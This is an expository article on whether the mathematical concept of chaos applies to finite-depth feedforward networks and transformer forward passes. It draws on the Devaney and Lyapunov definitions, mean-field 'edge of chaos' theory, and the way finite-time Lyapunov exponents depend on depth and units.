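# Whether the concept of chaos applies to finite-depth feedforward networks

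## What is chaos, and what happens in a forward pass?

Chaos is irregular behaviour in a system whose rule contains no randomness. The same starting state always leads to the same future, but two starting states that differ very slightly can lead to futures with little in common. Henri Poincaré found such behaviour in the late nineteenth century in the motion of three bodies under gravity. Edward Lorenz found it again in the 1960s while studying weather forecasts, and Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke named it in 1975. Chaos still has no generally accepted definition, as Hunt and Ott note in *Defining Chaos* (2015).

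A feedforward neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer transforms the numbers that the previous layer produced, and the computation ends after the last layer. Many image classifiers work this way, and so does a single forward pass (one computation of the output from the input) of a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Researchers have applied terms from chaos theory to such networks, and some have found what they regard as signs of chaos. Whether the term "chaos" fits depends on the definition, and the standard definitions all concern a rule that runs without end.

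### States, time and a rule

A dynamical system has three parts: a set of possible states, a time, and a rule that gives the state at a later time from the current state. A pendulum's state is its position and speed. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, sets out the usual formal requirement that moving a state forward by one length of time and then another must give the same result as moving it forward by their sum. For example, moving it by 3 units and then by 4 must give the same result as moving it by 7.

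If time comes in whole steps and the rule is the same at every step, the system is an iterated map. One function f takes a state to the next state, then takes that state to the one after it:

xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ)

Applying f repeatedly requires every output of f to be a valid input. The sequence x₀, f(x₀), f(f(x₀)), … is the orbit of x₀, and fⁿ denotes n applications of f. A state is periodic if its orbit returns to it after some number of steps. The orbit then repeats the same cycle forever, because the same rule acts on the same state.

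### Two definitions of chaos

The most widely used mathematical definition comes from a 1989 textbook by Robert Devaney. Banks, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *On Devaney's Definition of Chaos*, state it for a continuous map f on a space with a notion of distance. Devaney requires three properties:

- Sensitive dependence: there is a fixed distance δ such that every neighbourhood of every state x, however small, contains a state y whose orbit is at some step more than δ away from the orbit of x.
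- Transitivity: for any two open regions U and V of the space, some orbit that starts in U later enters V.
- Dense periodic orbits: every region, however small, contains a periodic state.

The definition of chaos does not need to include sensitive dependence, the property most people associate with chaos, because Banks and colleagues proved that transitivity and dense periodic orbits together imply it on any space with infinitely many states. Their argument starts from two periodic orbits that have no state in common. Any state x lies well away from at least one of them. There is a periodic state p close to x, and its orbit keeps returning to the neighbourhood of x. By transitivity, there is also a state y close to x whose orbit reaches the distant periodic orbit and follows it for a while. When p has returned and y is still near the distant orbit, the orbit of x cannot be near both, so it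 has separated from the orbit of p or y.

Chaos can be defined only if the number of steps is unlimited. If only the first hundred steps counted, sensitive dependence would fail, because each of the first hundred iterates of a continuous map is continuous, so all states close enough to a state x stay within a fixed distance δ of its orbit for all hundred steps. Transitivity would also fail, because a very small region visits only a hundred other small regions in that time and misses the rest of the space. A limit of a billion steps would have the same effect. Periodic orbits need unlimited time for a different reason: a return to an earlier state matters only if the rule continues to be applied afterwards.

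Physicists tend to use criteria that are easier to compute. Fitzpatrick (2011), in *Definition of Chaos*, a page of physics course notes, gives a working definition that most people in the field would accept, in which a deterministic system is chaotic if its long-run behaviour is aperiodic and depends sensitively on initial conditions. Fitzpatrick adds that the orbits must stay bounded, that the aperiodic ones must not be too rare, and that nearby orbits must separate exponentially fast. *Lyapunov exponent for Lipschitz maps* (2017) defines a single orbit of a map on the line as chaotic if it is bounded, does not approach a periodic orbit, and has a positive Lyapunov exponent.

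The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which a very small difference grows. For a map on the line, a tiny difference at x₀ becomes f′(x₀) times as large after one step, where f′ is the derivative. The next step multiplies it by f′(x₁), and so on along the orbit. Klages (2008), in the lecture notes *From Deterministic Chaos to Anomalous Diffusion*, takes the logarithm of this product, divides by the number of steps, and lets that number go to infinity:

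λ(x₀) = lim (n → ∞) (1/n) · [ ln |f′(x₀)| + ln |f′(x₁)| + … + ln |f′(xₙ₋₁)| ]

Small differences grow like e^(λn) when λ is positive and die out when it is negative. In a system with many coordinates, the growth depends on the direction of the difference. There are as many exponents as coordinates, and only the largest matters for chaos.

Because the exponent is an average taken in the limit of infinitely many steps, it describes the long run and does not depend on any finite stretch at the beginning of the orbit. If the first thousand steps shrank every difference and all later steps doubled it, the exponent would still be ln 2.

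The two definitions do not always agree. Robinson's *What is a Chaotic Attractor?* discusses a map on the surface of a doughnut that turns one angle by a fixed irrational amount and adds that angle to the other. Some orbits come arbitrarily close to every point, and neighbours drift apart, but only in proportion to the number of steps, so both exponents are zero. Robinson considers dense periodic orbits less central to chaos and requires only sensitive dependence and transitivity, which makes this map chaotic. Hunt and Ott would not call it chaotic, because such slow separation hampers prediction little compared with exponential separation. Their preferred definition, based on the growth of volumes, also covers rules that change over time, but it too relies on a limit as time goes to infinity.

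### The doubling map

The simplest example that satisfies both definitions is the doubling map, x → 2x mod 1. It takes a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, doubles it, and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Klages describes this as stretching and cutting. The map stretches the unit interval to twice its length, which moves neighbouring points apart, then cuts it in the middle and lays the two halves on top of each other, which keeps every point inside the interval.

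The derivative is 2 everywhere except at the cut, so every term in the average is ln 2, and the exponent is ln 2, about 0.693. For two actual starting points, take 0.8 and 0.800001, in exact arithmetic:

| Step | Orbit of 0.8 | Orbit of 0.800001 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.800001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.600032 | 0.000032 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.201024 | 0.001024 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 0.432768 | 0.032768 |
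| 19 | 0.4 | 0.924288 | 0.524288 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.848576 | 0.048576 |

After 19 steps the points are about half a unit apart, more than the average distance between two points picked at random from the interval. Starting them a million times closer delays this by only twenty steps. At step 20 the distance falls again, because the cut has put the two points back near each other. A nonzero difference can't keep doubling inside an interval of length 1, so the definition of the exponent first lets the initial difference shrink to zero and only then lets the number of steps grow.

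Devaney's conditions are easy to check here if one treats 0 and 1 as the same point, which closes the interval into a circle and makes the map continuous. Any small interval doubles in length at each step until it covers the whole circle, so the map is transitive. Every fraction of the form k/(2ⁿ − 1) returns to itself after n steps, and the gaps between these fractions shrink to zero as n grows, so periodic states are dense.

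The point 0.8 is one of them. Its orbit runs 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and back to 0.8. The exponent along this orbit is ln 2, but nobody would describe a cycle of four numbers as chaotic, and the physicists' definition excludes it for being periodic. An irrational starting point right next to 0.8 has the same exponent and an orbit that never repeats, so that orbit is chaotic. In base two the difference is visible, since each step of the map removes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. The orbit repeats only if the digits eventually do. (A computer stores a limited number of digits, and there the map behaves quite differently.)

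### Stretching without return

Without the cut, x → 2x acts on the whole number line. The derivative is still 2 and the exponent is still ln 2. The points 0.8 and 0.800001 are again exactly 0.524288 apart after 19 steps, but by then both have passed 419,000 and will never return. Sensitive dependence holds under the ordinary distance. The other two conditions fail, because 0 is the only periodic state and an orbit that starts near 5 never comes near 3.

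Banks and colleagues use the same rule, restricted to numbers above 1, to show that sensitive dependence on its own may not survive a change of coordinates. If one records the logarithm of x instead of x, doubling becomes adding ln 2 at every step, so two orbits always stay the same distance apart. In a closed and bounded region, however, sensitive dependence survives any continuous change of coordinates.

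A map on an unbounded space can still be chaotic. *The exponential map is chaotic* (Shen and Rempe-Gillen, 2014) compares the map x → eˣ on the real numbers with the same formula on the complex numbers. On the real line, every orbit goes to infinity. Neighbouring points end up far apart in ordinary distance, but their orbits all behave the same way, which the paper regards as stable. On the complex plane, the map is chaotic in Devaney's sense. Some orbits escape to infinity while others cycle or wander over the whole plane, and starting points of each kind lie arbitrarily close to every point.

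Chaos therefore requires more than stretching. Something also has to bring orbits back, so that the stretching acts on them repeatedly in the same region. This complicates applying the concept to networks. The distances in the table are the same with and without the cut for the first 19 steps. The chaotic map differs from the non-chaotic one in where its orbits go in the long run, and measuring how far two nearby points move apart in a few steps cannot detect that difference.

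### The forward pass as a composition

The plainest feedforward network is the multilayer perceptron. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, subtracts a vector of thresholds θ, and applies a simple nonlinear function g, such as the hyperbolic tangent, to every number in the result. If x⁽⁰⁾ is the input, layer ℓ computes

x⁽ℓ⁾ = g(W⁽ℓ⁾ x⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾ − θ⁽ℓ⁾)

A network with L layers is the composition F = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ acts first. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, treat the layer number as time and the list of numbers in a layer as the state. Kent does the same, with time running from 0 to L, and notes that the rule for adding times holds only while the sum stays in that range. In a 24-layer network, one can move forward 10 layers and then 12, but not 15 and then 12.

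The effect of a small change in the input follows from the chain rule, just as it does for an iterated map. Each layer has a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that turns a small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. For a perceptron the Jacobian of layer ℓ is D⁽ℓ⁾W⁽ℓ⁾, where D⁽ℓ⁾ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of g at the values the layer has just computed. A small change δx in the input becomes, after L layers,

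δx⁽ᴸ⁾ = D⁽ᴸ⁾W⁽ᴸ⁾ … D⁽²⁾W⁽²⁾ D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾ δx

For example, a toy network might have three layers with one neuron each, a weight of 2 in every layer, no thresholds, and the hyperbolic tangent for g. At the input 0.1, the three layers multiply a small change by about 1.92, 1.72 and 1.19, so the output changes by 3.9 times as much as the input. At the input 1, the neurons are close to saturation, where the tangent curve is nearly flat. The factors there are 0.14, 0.16 and 0.17, so the output changes by only 0.004 times as much as the input. The weights are the same in both cases, so a network's sensitivity depends on the input as well as the weights.

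In wider layers, direction matters too. If one layer doubles a difference along one axis and halves it along another, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together leave the difference unchanged. Multiplying each layer's largest stretch would give a factor of 4, so this method can overstate the result. Storm and colleagues use the largest stretch of the whole product to compute a growth rate per layer, which is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent.

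A transformer follows the same scheme with more elaborate layers. It first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. From there on, every token position has a vector of fixed length, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Normalisation steps keep the numbers in a moderate range. Because attention mixes positions, the state after a layer is the whole collection of vectors. If H stands for this collection and B for everything the layer adds, then

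H⁽ℓ⁾ = H⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾ + B⁽ℓ⁾(H⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾)

The Jacobian of such a layer is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of B. The layer therefore carries a small difference in its input forward unchanged and adds the change that difference causes in B's output. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) works in most detail with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with 24 layers, a residual stream of 896 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. If each layer doubled a difference in the same direction, a full pass would multiply that difference by almost 17 million, so even a short process can be extremely sensitive. Nobody can change a word by a millionth, so Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, test sensitivity by adding small changes to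 the embeddings, where they can control the size.

Jaca and colleagues also distinguish two paths through a language model. One follows a single token up through the layers of one forward pass, and the other follows the newest token at a fixed layer from one generation step to the next. Only the first path belongs to the forward pass, and it may fail to match the definitions of chaos in four ways. The pass has finite depth, so there is no infinite sequence of steps over which to take the limit. Each layer has its own weights, which makes the pass a non-autonomous system, meaning that its rule changes from step to step. Computers run the pass with finite precision, but the definitions require arbitrarily small differences. The pass also has no internal feedback, since the last layer's output returns to the first layer only if something outside the pass, such as the loop that Jones studies,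 puts it there.

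## Where does the phrase "chaotic network" come from?

The phrase comes from networks that do feed their output back into themselves. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, studied a large group of model neurons with random connections, in which every neuron influences the others continuously. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, write the model for N neurons as

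τ dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the total input to neuron i, and τ sets the speed. The connection strengths Jᵢⱼ are random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation g/√N, and they stay fixed once chosen. The first term on the right makes activity decay, and the second sustains it. If g is below 1, activity decays to zero. If g is above 1 and the network is very large, activity never settles, and its largest Lyapunov exponent is positive. *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024) attributes this chaos to the disorder in the connections.

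This is chaos in the literal sense. The same equation with the same connections applies indefinitely, and the activity stays bounded because tanh stays between −1 and 1. Engelken and colleagues computed all N Lyapunov exponents in simulations and found that the number of positive ones grows in proportion to the size of the network. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) derives the full set of exponents for large N and confirms this.

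Unrolling a recurrent network, with a new layer for each time step, gives an infinitely deep feedforward network whose layers all have the same weights. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) applied the mean-field method, and the word "chaotic" along with it, to networks with a finite number of layers and new random weights in each.

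### The length map and the correlation map

Poole and colleagues studied untrained networks in which layer ℓ computes

hᵢ⁽ℓ⁾ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ⁽ℓ⁾ φ(hⱼ⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾) + bᵢ⁽ℓ⁾

Here φ is the activation function, such as tanh, and the biases b are thresholds with the sign reversed. With N neurons per layer, the weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance σw²/N. The biases have mean zero and variance σb². The theory describes what happens for given values of σw² and σb².

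It begins with a single input and its squared length per neuron, q, which is the average of hᵢ² over a layer. Each hᵢ is a sum of many independent random terms, so in a wide layer the values follow a bell curve with variance q. To get q for the next layer, one averages φ² over this bell curve, multiplies by the weight variance and adds the bias variance:

q⁽ℓ⁾ = σw² · E[ φ(√q⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾ · z)² ] + σb²

E is the average over z, a random number from a bell curve with variance 1. This length map contains no individual weights because, in the mean-field limit, the differences between neurons average out and a random network follows a deterministic rule. For tanh with non-zero biases, the map has a single stable fixed point, q*. In simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer, the length typically settled at q* in about 4 layers, whatever its starting value.

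The second map follows two inputs through the same network. Their correlation c is 1 if their vectors in a layer are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Once both lengths have settled at q*, the same reasoning gives

c⁽ℓ⁾ = ( σw² · E[ φ(u₁) φ(u₂) ] + σb² ) / q*

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian random numbers with variance q* and correlation c⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. What matters is whether it is stable.

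Suppose that the two inputs differ by a small amount δⱼ at neuron j. Subtracting one layer equation from the other removes the bias, which is the same for both. The difference φ(hⱼ + δⱼ) − φ(hⱼ) is approximately φ′(hⱼ)δⱼ. After multiplication by the random weights, the mean squared difference in the next layer is therefore χ₁ times as large, where

χ₁ = σw² · E[ φ′(√q* · z)² ]

The mean squared difference between two inputs of length q* equals 2q*(1 − c), so 1 − c also grows or shrinks by the factor χ₁. χ₁ is therefore the slope of the correlation map at c = 1. Nearby inputs converge when χ₁ is below 1, the ordered phase, and separate when it is above 1, the chaotic phase. The boundary at χ₁ = 1 is called the "edge of chaos".

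Larger weights raise χ₁ by amplifying differences more, but they also lower it by increasing q*, which pushes more neurons into the flat part of tanh. Biases make the two inputs more similar, because they add the same numbers to both. Without biases, the boundary for tanh is at σw² = 1, which corresponds to g = 1 in the recurrent model. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) reports that it is at σw² ≈ 1.95 when the bias variance is 0.09, the value Poole and colleagues used in their simulations.

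### The chaotic phase ends at a fixed point

The correlation map takes a simple form if φ is the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh. With no biases and a weight variance of about 6.31, q* is 4.5, χ₁ is about 1.84, and the map is

c → arcsin(0.9c) / arcsin(0.9)

The table follows two pairs of inputs, one almost identical and one only moderately similar.

| Layer | Correlation of the first pair | Correlation of the second pair |
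|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 0.959 | 0.063 |
| 15 | 0.658 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.266 | 0.007 |
| 30 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Both pairs approach a correlation of 0, the other fixed point of this map. With non-zero biases, the second fixed point, c*, generally lies between 0 and 1. In the simulations with 1,000 tanh neurons per layer, correlations typically took about 20 layers to get close to c*.

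The repeated rule here maps one number, the correlation between two inputs, from each layer to the next. The rule is the same at every layer because the weights, though different, have the same statistics. This map is not chaotic. For an activation function that never decreases, such as tanh, a higher correlation in one layer never leads to a lower one in the next. A continuous map of an interval with this property moves every orbit steadily towards a fixed point or leaves it on one. "Chaotic" means only that the fixed point at c = 1 is unstable, so almost identical inputs become less alike until their correlation reaches c*.

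The network's states keep changing from layer to layer even after their correlation settles, since the correlation map describes only the average relation between two states. The doubling map behaves similarly. If many pairs of orbits start at random, with small random distances between the partners, the average distance between partners settles at one third while the orbits keep moving.

Poole and colleagues also found stretching combined with return, which distinguishes the doubling map from plain doubling. They sent a circle of inputs through random networks. In the chaotic phase, the image of the circle grew longer and more tangled from layer to layer, although its points kept roughly the same length q*. A curve that keeps growing inside a limited region has to bend back on itself. Poole and colleagues relate the logarithm of χ₁ to the Lyapunov exponent, but note that a feedforward network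 cuts the dynamics off at a finite depth, which makes them "a form of transient chaos". Physicists use that term for systems that behave chaotically only for a time.

### How deep a network can be trained

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned the theory into a guide for training. Close to the fixed point c*, the remaining deviation shrinks by a constant factor per layer, so it behaves like e^(−ℓ/ξ). The number ξ is the correlation depth scale:

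1/ξ = −ln( σw² · E[ φ′(u₁) φ′(u₂) ] )

Here u₁ and u₂ have correlation c*. In the ordered phase c* is 1, and the formula reduces to 1/ξ = −ln χ₁. In the error-function example, ξ is about 4.6 layers. At the edge of chaos, ξ becomes infinite, and correlations approach their limit as a power law, which is much slower than an exponential.

Away from the edge, a deep enough network of this kind loses information about how similar its inputs were. In the ordered phase, all inputs end up looking alike. In the chaotic phase, all pairs of different inputs end up equally far apart, so a picture of a 3 is as far from another 3 as from an 8.

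Gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, pass backward through the layers. Each layer multiplies their mean square by χ₁, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed this in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, where the gradients changed exponentially over many orders of magnitude. They then trained networks with 10 to 300 layers on two standard image datasets, with weight variances from 1 to 4. Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ. They observed the factor of 6 but had no explanation for it.

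In their experiments, very deep networks could be trained only if their initial weights were close to the edge of chaos. This practical use is probably a bigger reason that people still use the vocabulary of chaos than any claim about chaos itself. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, still call the best starting point for signals and gradients "the transition to chaos".

In this theory, inputs can also separate because of noise rather than sensitivity, and the definitions of chaos exclude noise. Dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons, introduces such noise. If it switches off different neurons for two copies of the same input, the copies separate, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point and the sharp boundary disappears. Switching off only 1 per cent of the neurons was enough to limit the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

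### ReLU: growth without separation

Schoenholz and colleagues note that their framework does not cover unbounded activation functions such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, the length of a vector may not settle, and the stretch factor can then be misleading.

ReLU keeps only the positive half of the bell curve, so without biases the length map is q → (σw²/2)·q. Each layer also multiplies a small squared difference by σw²/2. If the weight variance σw² is above 2, lengths, differences and gradients all grow exponentially, and the network is in the chaotic phase if judged by the stretch factor alone.

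The correlation behaves differently, because one has to divide by the length, which grows by the same factor. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, give the average E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] for ReLU in closed form. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, so that c = cos θ, dividing by the new length gives

c → ( sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ) / π

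The weight variance cancels out of this map, whose slope is 1 − θ/π. The slope is 1 for identical inputs and less than 1 for all others, so no choice of weight variance makes nearby inputs separate in angle. Instead, all inputs slowly turn towards the same direction. Two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer and 0.87 after ten. If the weight variance is 4, each vector grows 32-fold in length over those ten layers, and the distance between the two grows about 11-fold.

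Multiplying all weights of a bias-free ReLU network with L layers by a positive number a only multiplies every output by aᴸ. An image classifier that picks the class with the largest output would still give the same answers. The map x → 2x on the entire real line behaves the same way, since it stretches distances but never brings points back. Large gradients are a problem for training, but in this case they do not show that the network treats similar inputs differently.

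### First infinitely wide, then deep

The maps for q and c are exact only if the width goes to infinity first, with the number of layers fixed. The theory then describes what happens as the number of layers grows. In a network of finite width, the averages over neurons fluctuate, and the fluctuations build up from layer to layer.

Bahri and colleagues work this out for a network without activation functions or biases. At infinite width, the squared values of two neurons in the same layer are uncorrelated. At width n and depth ℓ, their covariance divided by the product of their averages is

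(1 + 2/n)^ℓ − 1

As long as the depth is much smaller than the width, this is about 2ℓ/n. For 20 layers of 1,000 neurons it is 4 per cent, and the mean-field theory works well. For 100 layers of 50 neurons it is almost 5,000 per cent, and the average is a poor guide to any particular network. If one fixed the width and let the depth go to infinity first, the correction would grow without limit. The ratio of depth to width appears in earlier work that Caesar cites, including a 2020 paper by Hanin and Nica on products of large random matrices.

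Such fluctuations also move the edge of chaos. Caesar explains this with a simple example in which every layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. Averaged over many networks, the squared distance stays the same, because a few networks with many factors of 1.1 offset the decrease in the others. In a typical network, the squared distance falls by 1 per cent every two layers, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

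For tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05, Caesar finds that the boundary for a typical network is higher than the mean-field boundary by about 8/N in weight variance, while the boundary for the average over networks is lower than the mean-field one. A network with 64 neurons per layer that sits exactly on the mean-field boundary would be classified as critical under infinite-width theory, but it shrinks squared distances by a factor of 14 over a hundred layers, which is ordered behaviour. Close to the boundary, the label "chaotic" may therefore depend on the width and on whether it refers to one network or to an average over many.

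### Residual networks and transformers before training

In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its input, as in the residual stream of a transformer. Yang and Schoenholz extended the mean-field theory to such networks in 2017. Bahri and colleagues give the basic recursion, in which each layer adds to the length and covariance carried over from the previous layer. With tanh and a full-strength connection, the length keeps growing roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

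As the length grows, more neurons end up in the flat part of tanh, and each layer amplifies small differences less than the one before. The recursion implies that a small difference grows roughly like e^(k√ℓ), with a constant k, compared with e^(kℓ) for the plain network in its chaotic phase. Nearby inputs still separate, even in angle, but the growth rate per layer tends to zero, so the Lyapunov exponent would be zero even with infinitely many layers. Under a definition that requires exponential separation, this would not be chaos.

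Transformers also have attention. *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) treats the tokens of one input as particles that move and interact as they pass through the layers. The model has random weights, residual connections and normalisation, and every token can attend to every other. The calculation starts with the same angle between every pair of tokens to keep it manageable.

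Cowsik and colleagues find an ordered phase, in which the tokens collapse onto a single line, and a chaotic phase, in which they repel each other. The chaotic phase again ends in a fixed arrangement, a regular simplex, in which all pairs of tokens have the same angle. (With three tokens, this is an equilateral triangle.)

They derive one exponent for the angles between tokens and another for the gradients. In the plain networks of Poole and colleagues, χ₁ controls both the separation of inputs and the growth of gradients, so both change behavior at the same boundary. In these transformers the two boundaries differ, so there are four combinations of token and gradient behavior. In their experiments, the two exponents before training were good predictors of the test loss after training, which was lowest where both exponents were zero.

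The angles in this model are between tokens of the same text, whereas sensitive dependence concerns two slightly different versions of a text. The gradient exponent comes closer to measuring that. One of the four combinations is a chaotic phase with vanishing gradients, in which the tokens move apart but small changes in the early layers affect the output less and less as the network gets deeper. A transformer can therefore be "chaotic" in this sense and still be insensitive to small changes. These results are for transformers with random weights, and trained transformers have to be measured separately.

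Recent work still uses the vocabulary for new designs. In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) randomly gave each neuron either tanh, which makes the activity shrink with depth, or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU that makes it grow. They calculated that, for very small inputs, the two effects balance when 91 per cent of the neurons use Swish. In simulations of 20-layer networks with 500 neurons per layer and larger inputs, the balance was at about 83 per cent.

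Lesser and Chowdhury also measured a Lyapunov exponent by averaging the logarithm of the stretch over the layers after the fifth. It changed from negative to positive at the same 83 per cent, and they call the positive side chaotic. However, activity also grows on that side, so, as with ReLU, a positive exponent alone does not show that inputs separate in angle.

The transition between the ordered and chaotic phases is sharp only in the limit of infinite depth. In a finite network it is gradual, and the number of layers needed to tell the two phases apart is inversely proportional to the distance from the balance point. In a network with far fewer layers than that, the output activity is nearly the same size in both phases, so it can't be used to tell which phase the network is in.

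## Can a process that stops after a fixed number of steps be chaotic?

The standard definitions of chaos describe behavior over unlimited time, so strictly speaking they do not classify a forward pass as either chaotic or non-chaotic. Suppose someone extends a 32-layer network with infinitely many further layers. The whole sequence can be chaotic if the new layers stretch and fold like the doubling map, but not if they shrink every difference. The first 32 layers are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine whether the sequence is chaotic.

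Mathematicians who study systems over a limited time know this problem. Concepts defined by a limit do not apply directly there, as *Linearization of Hyperbolic Finite-Time Processes* (2011) notes, so the field has built finite-time versions of them. The version that researchers use for networks is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. If Λ(x) is the largest factor by which L layers together stretch a very small difference at the input x, the exponent is

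λ(x) = (1/L) · ln Λ(x)

The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent at an input x is positive if at least one small difference at x is larger at the output than at the input. One can compute it for any network whose layers have derivatives, so a positive value is not very informative.

### Every smooth function has a growth rate

The function F(x) = 1000x is not chaotic, and its exponent per layer depends on how many layers it is written as. As a single layer, it has an exponent of ln 1000, about 6.9. Written as ten layers that each multiply by about 2, it has an exponent of 0.69 per layer, practically the same as the doubling map's. Written as a hundred layers, it has an exponent of 0.069 per layer.

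The number of steps changes the size of the exponent but not its sign. However, a finite-time exponent can be positive even when the true exponent is zero, as with the doughnut map from the first section. After n steps, that map has stretched some differences by a factor of about n, so its finite-time exponent is roughly ln(n)/n, which is 0.23 after 10 steps, 0.13 after 24 and 0.05 after 100. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, accordingly call a positive exponent, whether finite-time or not, an indicator of chaos and not a proof.

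Counting steps is also a practical problem. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, computed input-to-output exponents for 80 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. All the exponents were positive, and the more accurate networks tended to have smaller ones. The networks had very different designs, and the calculation divided by each network's number of modules, so a network with more modules would have a smaller exponent even if it stretched differences by the same total factor. Vock and Meisel therefore also checked the total factor, Λ, which was also lower in more accurate networks.

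They also compared two sets of weights for the same architectures, the original and one from an improved training recipe, so the number of modules could not affect the comparison. Accuracy rose by a median of 2.8 per cent and Λ fell by a median of 0.27, although the change in Λ varied greatly between models. This is fairly good evidence that total sensitivity and accuracy are related, but it doesn't show that any of the 80 networks is chaotic.

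### The exponent depends on the units

Imagine a 32-layer network that estimates a person's height from a photograph. If it gives the answer in millimetres instead of metres, every difference in its output becomes 1,000 times as large, and the exponent rises by

ln(1000) / 32 ≈ 0.22 per layer

A network with an exponent of −0.10 in metres has an exponent of +0.12 in millimetres. With 320 layers, the change would be only 0.022, and it approaches zero as the depth goes to infinity.

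The original definition of Lyapunov exponents takes a limit partly because the result then does not depend on how one measures distance. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (2008), a review, points out that the true exponents have this property, whereas finite-time values depend on both the measure of distance and the coordinates. If two measures of distance never differ by more than a fixed factor K at the start or the end, the logarithms of the stretching they give differ by at most 2 ln K. Divided by the number of steps, this difference goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

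For an iterated map, rescaling the units by the same factor everywhere doesn't change the measured growth in distance, even over a few steps. The initial and final states are the same kind of quantity, so the factor multiplies both distances and cancels in their ratio. But a classifier takes in pixel values and outputs class scores, which have no natural common unit.

The problem becomes serious when a study treats zero as a special value. Vock and Meisel call a network critical if its exponent is zero and supercritical if the exponent is positive. In one of their experiments the networks had 1,000 layers, so even a thousandfold change of units would have moved the exponent by only 0.007. But the networks in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (Vock and Meisel, 2026) have nine hidden layers. Their inputs are images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled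 to run from −1 to 1. In the original grey levels, which run from 0 to 255, each input difference would be 127.5 times as large, and the exponent would be about 0.5 lower. A network that is critical on the −1 to 1 scale would be clearly subcritical in grey levels, even though its predictions for the same images would be the same.

The pixel scale also sets the threshold for the local rule that Vock and Meisel use. The rule strengthens a neuron's incoming connections if its activity varies less between images than the pixels do on average, and weakens them if it varies more. With the rule alone, networks starting from weak and from strong connections all ended near an exponent of zero. With ordinary training alone, the exponent became more and more positive. Adding the rule to training held it near zero but lowered the accuracy. These comparisons between training methods are meaningful because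 the units stay the same throughout, but it is harder to justify calling an exponent of zero "critical" at this depth.

A change in the number of coordinates can have the same effect as a change of units. Liu, Akashi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks*, measured finite-time exponents of several trained networks and wrote that they had found "the essence of chaos" in them. For one of these networks, the image classifier ResNet50, the exponent was positive overall but negative in the last averaging layer, where they said features contract. In the standard version of ResNet50, this layer replaces 49 numbers with their average. The largest stretch from averaging 49 numbers is 1/7, so the layer's exponent is −1.95 for every image, whether or not the network has been trained.

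Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image. The exponents were negative in the compressing half and positive in the reconstructing half. A change in the number of coordinates can by itself cause part of such a difference. For example, a layer that outputs four copies of each number doubles all distances.

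### Physical systems also stop

One reply to the objection is that it would rule out every observed case of chaos. A double pendulum loses energy to friction and comes to rest after a few minutes, and every weather record has a beginning and an end. Physicists still describe the pendulum and the weather as chaotic. They mean that an idealised version of each, which runs forever, is chaotic and that the real system resembles it closely for long enough.

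This reply is right that finite duration does not settle the matter by itself. But the idealisation works for a pendulum because the same law of motion applies throughout, so everyone agrees on what a longer run would be, and one can often make a longer run to check. A trained 32-layer network has no 33rd layer, and its design does not specify what one would do, so anyone extending the network has to invent it.

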